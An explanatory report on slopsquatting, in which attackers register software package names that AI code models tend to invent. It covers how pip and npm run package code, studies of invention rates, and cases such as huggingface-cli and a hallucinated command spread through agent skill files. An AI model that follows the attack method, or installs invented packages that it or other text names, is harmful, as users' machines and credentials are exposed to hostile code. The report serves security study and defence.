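# Invented package names, malicious registries and AI agents that install their own software dependencies

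## What happens when a person or an AI agent installs a package?

Programmers write only part of the code in a modern program. The rest comes in packages, bundles of reusable code that somebody has published under a name and a version number. Public services called registries store packages and deliver them by name. PyPI is the registry for the Python language, and npm is the one for JavaScript. A package manager is the program that finds, downloads and installs packages. Python's is pip, and JavaScript's is also called npm. A dependency is any package that a program or another package needs to run.

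Language models now do much of the work of installing packages. A coding agent is a language model that runs commands and edits files in a loop to complete a software task, and it routinely installs packages. Models sometimes name packages that do not exist, an error that researchers call package hallucination. In an attack called slopsquatting, someone guesses which name a model will invent, registers it, puts hostile code behind it and waits for it to be installed. How much harm this can do depends on how installation ordinarily works, a process that predates language models and relies on whoever types a package's name knowing what it refers to.

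### One command, step by step

The command `pip install requests` fetches a popular package for making web requests. pip looks up the name on PyPI, which returns a list of the files under that name. If there are none, pip stops with an error, so an invented name becomes dangerous only once somebody has registered it.

If there are files, pip selects the latest stable version that fits the user's constraints, unless the user asks for a particular one. Two people who run the same command a week apart can therefore receive different code.

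The requests package depends on several others, which may have dependencies of their own. Next, pip works through this whole tree and installs each dependency before the package that needs it. Other people chose every package in the tree except the one the user named.

Up to this point pip has mostly read lists, but a stranger's code can run early in the process. Python packages come in two forms, wheels and source archives. pip only has to unpack a wheel, but it must have a source archive built first. According to pip's *Build System Interface*, pip leaves the build to a "build backend", a program that the package's author chooses and that can bring in further dependencies. Building a source archive therefore means running code the author chose. pip does this in what its manual calls an isolated environment, but this is a temporary directory that keeps build tools from clashing with the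 user's installed packages, and it doesn't protect against hostile code.

The build can also happen when the user has not asked to install anything. Embrace The Red's *Malicious Python Packages and Code Execution via pip download* showed that downloading a source archive with pip runs its `setup.py`, the traditional build script. For the same reason, the developer zahlman warns in *Python packaging* against using pip even for a "dry run" on an untrusted source archive. Popular packages rarely force a build. Veracode's *Devious Python Build Requirements* reported that only one of the 360 most-downloaded packages on PyPI lacked a wheel. But an attacker who publishes a package can choose to provide only a source archive.

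In JavaScript, the equivalent opening is the install script, package code that runs automatically during installation. For years, npm ran every dependency's install scripts without asking. Since July 2026, version 12 has skipped these scripts unless the project explicitly allows them, a change that GitHub, npm's owner, announced in *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026). npm records approvals in the project's `package.json` file and by default ties each one to the version the user reviewed, but a single command can also approve all scripts at once. An agent with command-line access can run that command as easily as a person can, and older versions of npm still run install scripts without asking.

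Blocking install scripts doesn't stop a package's code from running at the last step, the first import. A Python program loads an installed package with an import statement, which runs the package's top-level code. According to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *How to Vet a Python Package Before Installing It*, many malicious uploads to PyPI run either at install or at first import. A coding agent often imports a package seconds after installing it, because it usually installs a package to run a program that uses it.

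At all of these points, the stranger's code has the permissions of whoever ran the command. On a programmer's laptop, those are usually the permissions of the programmer's own account, including access to any files and saved credentials it can read. If the user runs pip as administrator, pip keeps those permissions when it builds a source archive, as zahlman points out, so hostile code in the archive can control the whole machine.

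### Who may publish, and under what name

Anyone with an email address can put a package on either registry. PyPI's *Common questions* lists a verified address and two-factor login among its requirements, and npm also requires a verified address to publish. These rules make automated abuse somewhat harder, and PyPI now also rejects disposable addresses. The rules do not establish who a publisher is or what they intend. In the summer of 2025, more than 250 accounts published 1,525 empty projects on PyPI. PyPI's *Prohibiting inbox.ru email domain registrations* (2025) describes this as a possible dry run for a later attack.

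A package name goes to whoever claims it first, with a few exceptions. PyPI refuses names that clash with Python's built-in modules or that users could confuse with an existing project, and its administrators have banned some others. They banned `requirements.txt` because people who mean to install from a file of that name often leave out part of the command, which makes pip look for a package with that name. Under its *New Package Moniker rules*, npm strips the punctuation from a new name and compares the result with existing names, so nobody can publish `reactnative` while `react-native` exists. All these checks compare a new name with known names, so a plausible name that resembles none of them passes.

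No one reviews a package on PyPI before users can install it. PyPI describes itself as "a repository for distributing packages, not a service for auditing them". Its staff and volunteers remove malware when they find it, and can quarantine a suspicious project so nobody can install it while they investigate. But PyPI (2024) conceded that a service open to any publisher attracts "an unfortunately high amount of abuse".

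According to GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026), npm now scans each new package before anyone can install it, typically within about five minutes, and then releases it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It is unclear how much malware this will catch. OpenSourceMalware's *npm prepublication malware scanning* objects that npm was already scanning every version in 2025, when a single campaign published more than 150,000 malicious packages there within days. The scan now happens before release, which should shorten the time that detectable malware is available, but a scanner has nothing to detect in an empty package that only holds a name for later use.

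### The name in the code and the name in the registry

A programmer can get a Python package's name wrong because each package has two, one for the install command and one for the import statement, and they need not match. Cannon (2025), in *PEP 794*, a proposal to the Python community, gives the example of the image library that programs import as `PIL` and users install as `Pillow`. Cannon writes that there is no clean and accurate way to get from one name to the other. Under the proposal, package authors would record the import names alongside the package. Python's index of proposals lists the proposal as accepted, but tools would still have to treat the records as possibly false.

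Many people type `pip install sklearn` to install the machine-learning library scikit-learn, because its import name is `sklearn`. In October 2022 the `sklearn` package had about a fifth as many downloads as the real one. It is a placeholder that keeps the name out of malicious hands, and since December 2023 trying to install it has produced an error unless the user sets a particular environment variable. The package runs code during installation to check that variable. A malicious package under the same name could have read every other environment variable too, and programmers often keep passwords there.

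A model trained on a lot of code has been trained on many import statements. When a program fails because a module is missing, the obvious fix is to install a package with the same name, which is sometimes right. If no package has that name, someone has to notice and register it before an attacker does.

### Older attacks on names

Typosquatting means registering a misspelling of a real package's name in the hope that some users will mistype it. Python Security's *Packages and PyPI* traces the discussion to work by Nikolai Tschacher in June 2016, and reports that one set of uploads in May 2017 drew 10,685 downloads in five days. Its list of suspect names from that period, which has not yet been checked, includes `opencv`, `openssl` and `git`. These are the correctly spelled names of well-known programs, and a person might guess them without looking them up, so the exploitation of guessed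 names did not begin with AI. Typosquatting has continued since then, and Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *What Is a Python Supply Chain Attack?* reports that attackers uploaded more than 500 such packages to PyPI in two waves in March 2024, and that PyPI temporarily stopped accepting new accounts.

Dependency confusion can happen even when the package name is spelled correctly. Many companies keep private packages on an internal registry and configure their package managers to search both that registry and the public one. Suppose a company has a private package called `acme-utils` at version 1.2.0, and an attacker publishes a public package with the same name at version 99.0.0. If the company added its internal registry through pip's `--extra-index-url` option, pip installs the attacker's package, because it gives neither registry priority and picks the best match by version number.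 pip's maintainers now describe this use of the option as unsafe.

The security researcher Alex Birsan disclosed the technique in February 2021. Birsan had collected internal package names from leaked configuration files, error messages and public code, registered them, and got code running inside more than 35 organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and PayPal. The companies paid over $130,000 in rewards (Willison, 2021). The Daily Swig's *Novel supply chain attack detected in the wild* reported that others began using the method within days. npm's *Threats and Mitigations* says that npm can detect typosquatting but not dependency confusion. This makes sense because a public registry has no list of the names that companies use in private.

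### Slopsquatting

Both of these attacks exploit the name of a real package to target its users. Slopsquatting may not involve a real package. The attacker registers a name because AI models tend to invent it, and the victims are people or agents who follow a model's suggestion.

*Package Hallucinations* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2025) describes how an attacker can exploit invented package names. The attacker asks a model ordinary programming questions, collects the package names in its answers and checks which of them do not exist. The attacker then publishes malicious code under one of those names. Later, another user asks the model a similar question, gets the same name and installs the package. The attack works only if the model repeats the invented name. Checking whether a package exists is a poor test of whether it is safe, because the malicious package does exist once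 the attacker has uploaded it.

The practice had no name until April 2025, although the security researcher Bar Lanyado had documented it in 2023. Andrew Nesbitt, a developer who writes about package managers, was talking with Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation about the logs that registries keep of failed requests. These logs show which non-existent packages people try to install, and therefore which invented names an attacker would most want to own. Nesbitt said the attack needed a good name, and Larson suggested "slopsquatting", from "slop", slang for careless AI output. Nesbitt posted the term with a definition on the social network Mastodon, calling it "the AI brother of typosquatting". Willison (2025) reproduced the definition on 12 April.

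Nesbitt has also suggested that slopsquatting and dependency confusion could combine. If a model's training data included leaked company code, some of the names it appears to invent may belong to real private packages. An attacker who registered those names would reach the firms that use the packages, without having to search for the names as Birsan did. Nesbitt called this speculative and knew of no case.

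### When an agent runs the command

An agent's install command goes through the same steps as a person's, but nobody reads the package name first. According to Nesbitt, a developer who writes an import statement is asserting that they know which package they want, whereas with a model "nobody made that assertion". A person who copies a command from a chat window at least has the name in front of them. An agent can produce a name, install the package and import it before anyone looks, and if the first name fails, it can try another.

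The other change is scale. Suppose a model names a particular non-existent package in one attempt in a thousand, and that attempts are independent. The chance that it names the package at least once in n attempts is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, or about 63% for a thousand attempts and over 99.99% for ten thousand. A developer might work for years without meeting the bad name, while an organisation that runs many agents could meet it in an afternoon. Spracklen and colleagues similarly point out that when code assistants produce tens of millions of completions a day, even an error rate well below one percent yields tens of thousands of invented packages. Real attempts are not independent, though. If a task reliably prompts the same invented name, every agent that receives the task may ask for it.

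Training and testing involve this kind of repetition. A rollout is a model's complete attempt at one task, and developers may run thousands of rollouts on the same set of tasks. The agent's commands normally run in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment, so a malicious package starts with the sandbox's permissions rather than those of an employee's laptop. How much that helps depends on what the sandbox contains and what it can access.

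Three more terms describe ways to restrict what an agent can install. A mirror is an internal server that supplies copies of a registry's packages, either fetched on request or selected in advance. An allowlist is a list of permitted hosts or packages, and everything not on it is refused. A lockfile records the exact version of every dependency and usually its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the package file that changes if the file changes. A matching hash shows that a download is identical to the one on record, but according to snarky.ca's *How do you verify that PyPI can be trusted?*, the original download may already have contained compromised code.

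## How often do code models invent package names, and why?

Slopsquatting works only if an invented name recurs, so the risk depends on how often models invent names and how often the same name appears again, from the same model or a different one. Published rates of invention range from 0.22% to 94%, and much of that variation comes from differences in what researchers asked the models and how they counted invented names.

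### The 2024 baseline

Researchers have compared later results with those in *We Have a Package for You!*, which Spracklen and colleagues released in 2024 and presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. They tested 16 models, of which three were commercial models from OpenAI's GPT series and 13 were open models that anyone can download. Half of the prompts were popular questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow. For the other half, a language model turned descriptions of popular packages into programming tasks. Fourteen models wrote both Python and JavaScript and two wrote only Python, which makes 30 tests of 19,200 code samples each, or 576,000 in total.

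Import names can differ from package names, so the team gathered package names in three ways. They collected install commands, which appeared in about 7% of the output. They gave each code sample back to the model that wrote it and asked which packages the code required. They also showed the model the original prompt and asked which packages would be useful. They counted a name as invented if it was missing from the registries' lists of 10 January 2024.

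This produced 2.23 million package references, of which 440,445 (19.7%) named packages that did not exist. Those 440,445 references included 205,474 distinct names. The 19.7% is a share of package references, although summaries often give it as a share of code samples. Most of the 2.23 million references were answers to direct questions about packages.

On average, commercial models invented 5.2% of their package references and open models invented 21.7%. Both figures are unweighted averages of the rates in individual tests, so a model that named few packages counts as much as one that named many. The paper's text presents its lowest rate, GPT-4 Turbo's 3.59%, as an overall figure, but the detailed results show that it covers only Python. The model's rate was 4.00% for JavaScript and 3.76% for the two languages combined.

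To test whether invented names recur, the team took 500 prompts that had already produced one and ran each prompt ten more times. In 43% of cases the same name returned in all ten runs, and in 39% it never returned. Invented names therefore tend to recur almost every time or hardly ever, and an attacker can find the recurring ones by running a prompt a few times.

The 43% applies only to Python prompts that had already produced an invented name once, on four of the models. It may also depend on temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. In the main experiment, the team asked its package questions at a temperature of 0.01, where a model gives nearly the same answer every time. The team does not state whether the repetition test used that setting too. If it did, models would repeat names less often in ordinary use at a higher temperature.

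Different models seldom agreed. Only one model produced each of 81% of the distinct invented names.

### Five models from 2026

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, ran the same prompts on five newer models in April 2026. The study covers one answer per prompt from each model, except for five missing answers, for a total of 199,840 answers, which Churilov calls generations. The fourth version of the paper, from November 2026, reports the share of each model's package mentions that are invented and the share of all its generations that contain at least one invented name.

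| Model | Invented, share of mentions | Generations with an invented name | Python mentions | JavaScript mentions | Generations without usable code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 4.38% | 2.04% | 1.27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 5.13% | 1.67% | 18.77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 5.64% | 2.74% | 8.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 5.51% | 2.93% | 1.97% |
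| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 5.95% | 2.67% | 31.51% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the worst rate by mentions and the best by generations. It returned no usable code for almost a third of the prompts, so those answers could not contain an invented package name. Excluding them raises its rate by generations to about 3.1%, in the middle of the group. The rate by mentions is the relevant one for deciding whether to trust a particular package name. Estimating how often a fleet of agents will produce invented names requires the rate by generations and the share of tasks that call for packages.

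Churilov concludes that the 2026 models invent package names about as often as the best commercial models did in 2024, and that open models have caught up. The claim about open models rests on only one, DeepSeek V3.2, whose rate falls within the range of the commercial models. The comparison with 2024 is weaker than it looks because the two studies collected names differently. Churilov took them from install commands and import statements in the models' answers. Spracklen and colleagues got most of theirs by asking models for lists of packages. When they asked which packages would be useful for a task, their instructions required the reply to begin with a package name, so a model had to name one even if the task needed none.

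The results reversed between the two studies, which suggests that this mattered. In 2024, almost every model invented package names at a higher rate on the Stack Overflow questions, many of which need no package, than on the tasks derived from package descriptions. In 2026, every model had a lower rate on the Stack Overflow questions. If the 2024 method inflated the rates, models may since have got worse at choosing packages while writing code, stayed the same, or improved less than other evidence would suggest, and the two studies are not enough to determine which.

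### How one model's count fell from 1,394 to 1,098

Many accounts still quote figures that the fourth version of Churilov's paper has replaced: invention rates of 4.62% to 6.10% of mentions, and 127 names that all five models invented. The earlier versions checked names against lists from 2025, counted the import names of real packages as invented packages, and included some numbers that the stored data do not reproduce.

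Claude Haiku 4.5 shows how much these choices matter. Under the old method it had 1,394 invented mentions. Churilov removed:

- 189 that were import names of real packages, such as `PIL`
- 51 whose packages already existed when the model named them but were missing from the old list
- 44 that no registry would accept as package names, so no attacker could register them
- 11 for which the registries gave no clear answer
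- 1 that was a spelling variant of an existing package.

That left 1,098, or 3.63% of mentions instead of 4.62%. The count fell by 21%, although the model and its answers hadn't changed. The counts for the other four models fell by similar percentages.

The new method checks each name against the live registry in two ways on both 7 and 8 November, and treats a name as absent only if all four checks fail to find it. It also compares each package's creation date with the time of the model's answer, so a name still counts as invented if somebody registered it afterwards. This happened to about 1% of invented names within six months.

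Churilov counts an import name if a model writes it in an install command, because pip will fetch whatever package has that exact name. Churilov excludes names that appear only in import statements, because that code is correct. But an agent may turn an import name into an install command when a module is missing, so some of the 189 mentions that Churilov removed could lead an agent to a hostile package.

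The corrected rates still contain errors in both directions. Churilov recognised import names with a table of about 1,157 entries, so rarer import names still count as inventions. The software that extracted names could also miss inventions, because it read only the first package in each `pip install` command and ignored other package managers, such as uv and yarn.

### Other definitions and other rates

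All of these counts depend on what "does not exist" means. *Importing Phantoms* (Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) counts a package as invented if the registry does not have it, or if somebody first registered it after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data ends. If the cutoff is unknown, the paper uses a date 90 days before the model's release. Under this definition, an attacker can't make an invented name valid by registering it. The definition suits a model that works from memory, but if an agent looked up a genuine new package and installed it, the package would be wrongly counted as invented.

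Their rate is the share of prompts that led to at least one invented package. Across 11 models and three languages, it ranged from 0.22% to 46.15%. Each model answered 455 prompts per language, so the lowest rate represents a single prompt. The tasks included configuring an old network card, drawing on a 1970s graphics terminal and creating a table in a database that does not exist. The high rates therefore show how models handle unfamiliar tasks and are a poor guide to everyday programming.

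Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026) found much higher rates for leading commercial models writing Rust than Churilov did. In *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, they tested six models, including GPT-5, on 2,794 tasks and classed 22.23% of 48,494 references to crates (Rust's packages) as invented. Rates ranged from 16.18% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 26.90% for Claude 4 Opus.

These rates are probably far too high as measures of invented packages. The authors report that 45.47% of the inventions were names from inside other packages, mostly Rust's standard library, that the code seemed to treat as packages. Their software takes the first part of a path in the code as a package name, so by their description it would also flag a standard type that the program had imported correctly. Five of the ten most frequent "invented" names are standard types with a stray letter t in front, which looks like a misread tab character.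 Errors like these would also help explain why the rate hardly changed with a model's size or temperature. Also, mentioning a package in Rust source code doesn't download it until somebody adds it to the project's list of dependencies.

The averaging method can also change the rate. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports two rates for a small DeepSeek model writing Python. The model invented 1,077 of the 3,024 package names it produced, or 35.6%. Averaging the rates for each prompt gives 20.7%, because every answer then has equal weight, even one with a long list of invented names.

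*WildCode Revisited* (Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues, 2025), which extends a paper on the WildCode dataset, covers the largest set of real conversations. It examines code that ChatGPT wrote for users in 82,843 conversations between April 2023 and May 2024. Of the 1,984 distinct Python modules in that code, 285 (14.4%) did not exist. For JavaScript, the figure was 21 of 606 (3.5%). Invented names must make up a much smaller share of all mentions, because a popular package counts only once here however many programs import it, and no name that appeared in hundreds of code snippets was invented.

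These studies also cast doubt on whether Python has overtaken JavaScript in invented package names since 2024. Spracklen and colleagues found that models invented names more often in JavaScript than in Python, at 21.3% against 15.8% on average, while Churilov found the opposite for all five models. Churilov suggests that newer models have learned npm's naming habits better than Python's more varied ones. But Krishna and colleagues and Khanmohammadi and colleagues also found higher rates in Python, and they mostly tested models from 2023 and 2024. All three studies that found Python worse read names from import statements. This inflates Python's rate more than JavaScript's, because import and package names often differ in Python but usually match in JavaScript. Churilov corrects for part of this with a table of import names and still finds Python worse, so the method may not explain the whole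 difference. It is still a simpler explanation for the reversal than a change in the models.

Krishna and colleagues point out a further advantage for JavaScript. npm had nearly 3.4 million packages when they counted, against about 600,000 on PyPI, so a made-up JavaScript name is more likely to match a real package by chance. Every study here counts such a match as correct, even though the package may have nothing to do with the task. For example, one model recommended `pywfm` for reading oscilloscope files, but that package is an unrelated machine-learning tool from 2015.

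### One-off errors and shared names

One invented name that appears a thousand times is more useful to an attacker than a thousand names that each appear once. Most of the names Khanmohammadi and colleagues found appeared only once. In the ChatGPT conversations, this was true of 210 of the 285 invented Python modules, and none appeared as many as 50 times.

They also gave five newer models a selection of the original prompts. The models invented 47 of 403 distinct Python modules and 21 of 325 JavaScript packages, and each invented JavaScript name appeared only once. They conclude that newer models invent fewer names and make one-off errors rather than inventing the same packages as one another, but their figures give limited support to either claim. The share of invented names fell from 14.4% to 11.7% in Python but rose from 3.5% to 6.5% in JavaScript. They also report that 132 of the 47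 invented Python modules appeared only once, which is impossible.

Churilov found 104 names that all five models invented, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm. They make up under 5% of the 2,282 distinct invented names in the study but account for 2,699 of the 6,363 invented mentions, or 42%. An attacker who controlled one of these names could reach users of four providers. Some of the names are unavailable, however, because four of the npm names are in a section of the registry reserved for the organisation behind Ember, a JavaScript framework, and PyPI's rules block some of the Python names. After Churilov submitted an earlier, longer list, PyPI's security team replied that outsiders could register 41 of the Python names on it.

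The earlier figure of 127 fell to 104 mainly because 26 of the Python names came only from correct import statements. The earlier figure was also wrong under the old method, which gives 139 names from the stored data.

The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because the studies differ so much in size. Churilov's 16 shared npm names appeared 209 times in about 100,000 JavaScript answers, or roughly once in 480. Khanmohammadi and colleagues used 237 JavaScript prompts with five models, which makes about 1,200 answers. At Churilov's rate, two or three of those answers would contain a shared name, and the chance of seeing the same one twice would be small, so their test was too small to detect shared names. In 2026, as in 2024, most distinct invented names are rare, but a small group of common ones accounts for much of the exposure.

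### When the prompt already contains the name

In the cases so far, the model chose the package itself, which Krishna and colleagues call natural hallucination. They call it induced hallucination when the prompt asks for a package that does not exist and the model writes code for it anyway. Induced hallucination was nearly twice as common in their tests, although they made far fewer attempts to produce it.

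Newer tests find a much larger difference. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) gave 300 prompts to coding models that run on a user's own computer, and found invented package names at rates of 0 to 10% on routine tasks and 40 to 73% on prompts designed as bait. *Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) asked 17 open models to use packages that nobody had published. The models complied in 94% of cases for npm, 87% for Rust and 63% for PyPI. They went wrong in only 14% of cases when the request misspelled a real package name, apparently because the error was visible.

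DeepSeek V3.2 appears in both Churilov's study and this one. It invented 4.80% of its package mentions when it chose packages itself, but it accepted the invented name in all 22 requests for non-existent npm and Rust packages. Dasu and colleagues count an answer that writes the code as a failure, even if it first warns that the package may not exist. Such answers made up 19% of all failures in their benchmark, which also covers other kinds of impossible tasks, so they could explain only part of the difference.

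The failure rate also varied with the wording of the request. Across the whole benchmark, models failed on 64% of requests that presented the task as routine documentation work and 43% of those that came from someone learning the language. An agent's instructions usually resemble the documentation requests. Agents also read package names in bug reports, web pages and the output of other models, any of which could contain a name that a model invented earlier. The low rates for natural hallucination do not apply to an agent that has just read such a name.

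### Why models invent names

Spracklen and colleagues tested several simple explanations for package hallucination and called its cause an open question. Later studies added more explanations, but most of the evidence is indirect.

Deleted packages that models still remember explain almost none of the invented names, though Spracklen and colleagues had expected them to explain many. They listed 12,871 packages that had been available on PyPI between 2020 and 2022 and were later removed, and found only 133 of them among 76,489 distinct invented Python names.

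Random sampling explains only part of the problem. A model chooses each piece of text from a range of likely and unlikely candidates, and an unlikely choice could produce a false name. High temperatures increase the rate of invented names, which reached 31.8% for GPT-3.5 at the maximum setting. But when the team restricted the models to likely candidates, the rate rose slightly. This result and the names that recurred in all ten runs suggest that an invented name is often the model's most likely output.

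Some invented names exist in other languages and may come from them. Of the invented Python names, 8.7% were valid on npm and 0.8% on eight other registries combined. Leaving aside confusion with modules, Zheng and colleagues traced 38.9% of the frequently invented Rust names to other languages or platforms. Neither study estimated how many matches would occur by chance, which matters most for npm because it then had about five million names.

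A popular explanation is that models blend real names, joining the start of one to the end of another. Researchers have looked for signs of this by measuring edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn an invented name into the nearest real one. Spracklen and colleagues found that 13.4% of invented Python names were one or two changes from a real name, and almost half were six or more. In Rust, about 41% were within two changes. Of Churilov's 104 shared names, 54 were one change away.

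Edit distance can detect near misses, but it is a poor test for blending because a name made from halves of two real names can be far from both. In a crowded registry, an invented name can also be close to a real one by chance. Churilov first used a limit of two changes, then abandoned it because 81 of the 104 names qualified. A better test would compare invented names with plausible names that no model had produced, but none of these studies does that.

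Models may also confuse import names with package names, and use a name in an install command that they have mostly seen in import statements. Churilov suggests that tutorials which refer to packages by their module names lead several models to make the same mistake. An attacker could exploit this mistake in install commands, but the corrections to the counts don't measure how often models make it. They measure only how often researchers mistook a correct import for an invented name.

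Shared training text might explain why different companies' models invent the same names, since the companies all collect much of the same public material. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini overlapped most, sharing 344 of the 1,005 names that at least one of them invented. Churilov could not tell whether this came from shared text or from similar naming habits. The 2024 results are evidence against a simple version of this explanation, because several of those models belonged to the same families and presumably had the same training data, yet most of the names they invented differed. A direct test would search a model's training text for the names it invents, but nobody in these studies had access to the commercial models' training text.

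Lack of knowledge must play some part. In both 2024 and 2026, models did worse on prompts about recently popular packages and questions. If knowledge were the main problem, larger models should also do better, and the evidence on that is mixed:

- Krishna and colleagues found fewer inventions in larger models, with a correlation of −0.59 between the rate and the logarithm of model size.
- In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses*, the larger model in each family had a rate 16 to 21 percentage points lower.
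- Zheng and colleagues found no effect of size in Rust, though their counting errors could have hidden one.
- Churilov found that Claude Haiku 4.5 did better than Claude Sonnet 4.6, the larger model in the same family, and had no explanation.

Models can often recognise package names they have invented, but this ability does not reliably stop them from writing such names. When Spracklen and colleagues asked four models whether particular packages were valid, three identified their own inventions with more than 75% accuracy.

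General theories of hallucination may account for this, though nobody has tested them on package names. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues mathematically that the usual training objectives would produce errors even if the training data contained none. *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (Gao, Fan and colleagues, 2025) lists noisy data, weak grounding in what code means, and exposure bias as causes. Exposure bias arises because a model continues correct text in training but continues its own text in use. These theories explain why models make things up in general but do not predict which package names a model will invent.

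### The newest models and agents that can search

None of these studies tested the flagship models that the leading companies released in the second half of 2026. Churilov ran GPT-5.4-mini, a small model, with minimal reasoning and both Claude models without extended thinking. Stronger models with more time to reason could do better. None of the studies repeated the ten-run test on the 2026 models either. Churilov took one answer per prompt, which shows which names different models share but not how reliably each model repeats a name.

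Agents that can search the web or query a registry are a larger gap. Churilov excludes them and notes that looking packages up could eliminate the problem. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives a reason to doubt this, because its argument also covers models that search. If an agent looks up a name before installing the package and heeds the result, it would catch names that nobody has registered, but not those an attacker has already claimed.

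To measure how often agents try to install invented packages, a study would need to record every install command they run, including the ones that fail. Suppose an agent tries to install an invented package, gets an error, searches for the right name and finishes the task. Its final code contains no invented names, so every method described above would count this as a success. But the agent still ran a dangerous command, which was safe only because nobody had registered the name.

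## Have attackers used invented names?

People have registered package names that language models invented, and at least one of those packages carried malware. But no well-documented public case shows the whole attack, in which an attacker chooses a name because models invent it, somebody installs the package on a model's advice, and the code then does damage. Researchers have demonstrated most of these steps separately, usually with harmless packages.

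### What an attack needs

A slopsquatting attack works only if four conditions hold:

- **The name recurs.** Models, or people who copy from them, keep producing the same non-existent name.
- **The name is free.** The registry lets an outsider publish under it.
- **Someone installs it.** A person or an agent runs the command after the attacker has published the package and before the registry removes it.
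- **The code does harm.** It runs on a machine that holds something worth stealing or damaging.

The evidence that invented names recur is good. Before Spracklen and colleagues tested for repetition, the security researcher Bar Lanyado had run a similar test. *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, which Lanyado published in March 2024, describes taking 20 questions that had produced invented names and asking four models each question 100 times. It reports "repetitiveness" of 13.6% to 24.2%, depending on the model, but doesn't define the term, so the figures can't be compared with the 43% that Spracklen and colleagues found. Across the whole study, all four models produced the same 215 invented names.

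Many recurring names are also available to register, though this depends on the registry. Lanyado found that many invented names for the Go language were useless to an attacker, because Go has no central registry and the names pointed to accounts or web domains that other people already owned. The registry for Microsoft's .NET reserves prefixes for companies such as Microsoft and Google. PyPI and npm are more open. All five models in Churilov's study invented the same 16 npm names, and the security company Socket judged that outsiders could register 12 of them.

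Attackers don't need much money. Churilov estimates that the model fees for a study of that size came to about $1,160, and publishing a package costs nothing. There is much less evidence about who installs these packages and whether anyone has been harmed.

### Thousands of downloads for an empty package

Lanyado noticed that models' output repeatedly included instructions to install `huggingface-cli`, a package that did not exist. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, has a command-line tool of that name, but users get it by installing `huggingface_hub[cli]`. In December 2023 Lanyado published an empty package named `huggingface-cli`. It received more than 30,000 "authentic downloads" in three months.

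The Register's *AI hallucinates software packages and devs download them* (2024) reported that by February the installation guide for GraphTranslator, a research project from the Chinese company Alibaba, told users to install Lanyado's package. Lanyado also found that several other large companies used or recommended the package in their public code.

To separate real users from machines, Lanyado uploaded a second package with a meaningless name. Nobody would install that one on purpose, so its downloads should come from mirrors and security scanners that fetch everything new. This is a sensible control, but the text of the post doesn't give the control's download count or the calculation behind the word "authentic". Scanners may also fetch a package more often if it appears to belong to a well-known company, and a control with a meaningless name would not reveal that.

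Other accounts give about half that number. AI Incident Database's *Incident 731* and *Hallucination Creates Security Holes* both put the total at more than 15,000, the latter for roughly the same three months. These figures count downloads rather than people, and PyPI's download counts are "highly inaccurate", according to Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads*, because pip's cache hides repeat installations, scripts can inflate the total, and mirrors can raise or lower it. According to PyPI Stats, a site that publishes the counts, mirrors are likely to inflate the figures for less common packages. A single automated build that reinstalls its dependencies on every run could also add hundreds of downloads.

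Even the lower figure would be a large audience for an attacker. The part models played is less clear. `huggingface-cli` is a real command, so someone who knew it could have guessed the package name without AI, just as people guess `sklearn`. Anyone who followed Alibaba's guide would also have installed the package, whether or not the name in the guide came from a model. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes* also notes that it is unclear whether generated code caused the downloads. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that registering a plausible unused name can attract many installations, but weaker evidence that models cause them.

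### A name that spread by copying

Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, found an invented name, `react-codeshift`, that a model may have needed to invent only once, unlike the name in Lanyado's case, which models repeated. *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* traces it to a single change to a public code repository on 17 October 2025. The change added 47 "skills", which are text files of instructions for coding agents on particular kinds of task. A language model had written them, apparently without human review, and at least two contained instructions to run a package called `react-codeshift`.

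No such package existed. The name looks like a blend of `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`, two real tools for rewriting code automatically. The skills used npx, a program that downloads an npm package and runs it. npx prompts for confirmation before downloading anything new, but Eriksen expects agents and most people to agree.

The name appeared in 237 repositories by 14 January 2026, when Eriksen claimed it with an empty package. About 100 were copies of the original repository with the file still in the same place. One user had copied the file into more than 30 of their repositories, and someone had translated it into Japanese. None of the repositories was prominent.

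Rarely inventing names gives agents little protection here, because they read this name instead of inventing it. The copies could also mislead an agent that searches the web to check the name, because it would find dozens of pages that use the command as though it worked.

The package had only about 74 downloads on the first day, then 4, 1, 3, 1 and 3 on the next five. Eriksen attributes the first day's downloads to mirrors and scanners, and the rest to agents following the skills, because downloads of other unused names normally fall to zero after the first day. That is plausible, but npm's statistics don't identify who downloaded a package, so the later downloads could also have come from people following the same instructions or from late scanners. Lanyado's count for `huggingface-cli` averages more than 300 downloads a day, over a hundred times this package's daily average after the first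 day.

The 237 repositories contained the command before the package existed, but some later reports describe these references as downloads. *幽靈依賴* ("Phantom dependencies"; 張, 2026), a Chinese-language article, wrongly reports that the repositories automatically downloaded the package within weeks of its registration. A repository is a collection of files and downloads nothing until somebody runs a command from it.

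### What happened to 2,282 invented names

Lanyado and Eriksen each registered a name themselves, so their experiments don't show how often strangers do so. Churilov got some evidence of this by accident. On 29 April 2026, Churilov privately sent PyPI and Socket the list of names that all five models had invented. The next day the list went into a public repository by mistake, and it stayed there until 7 November. The study's other invented names remained private. If publication helps attackers, people should have registered the exposed names more often than the private ones.

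By 7 November, people had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names (1.1%). These were one of the 104 exposed names and 24 of the 2,178 private ones. The median time from leak to registration was 89 days for those 24 private names.

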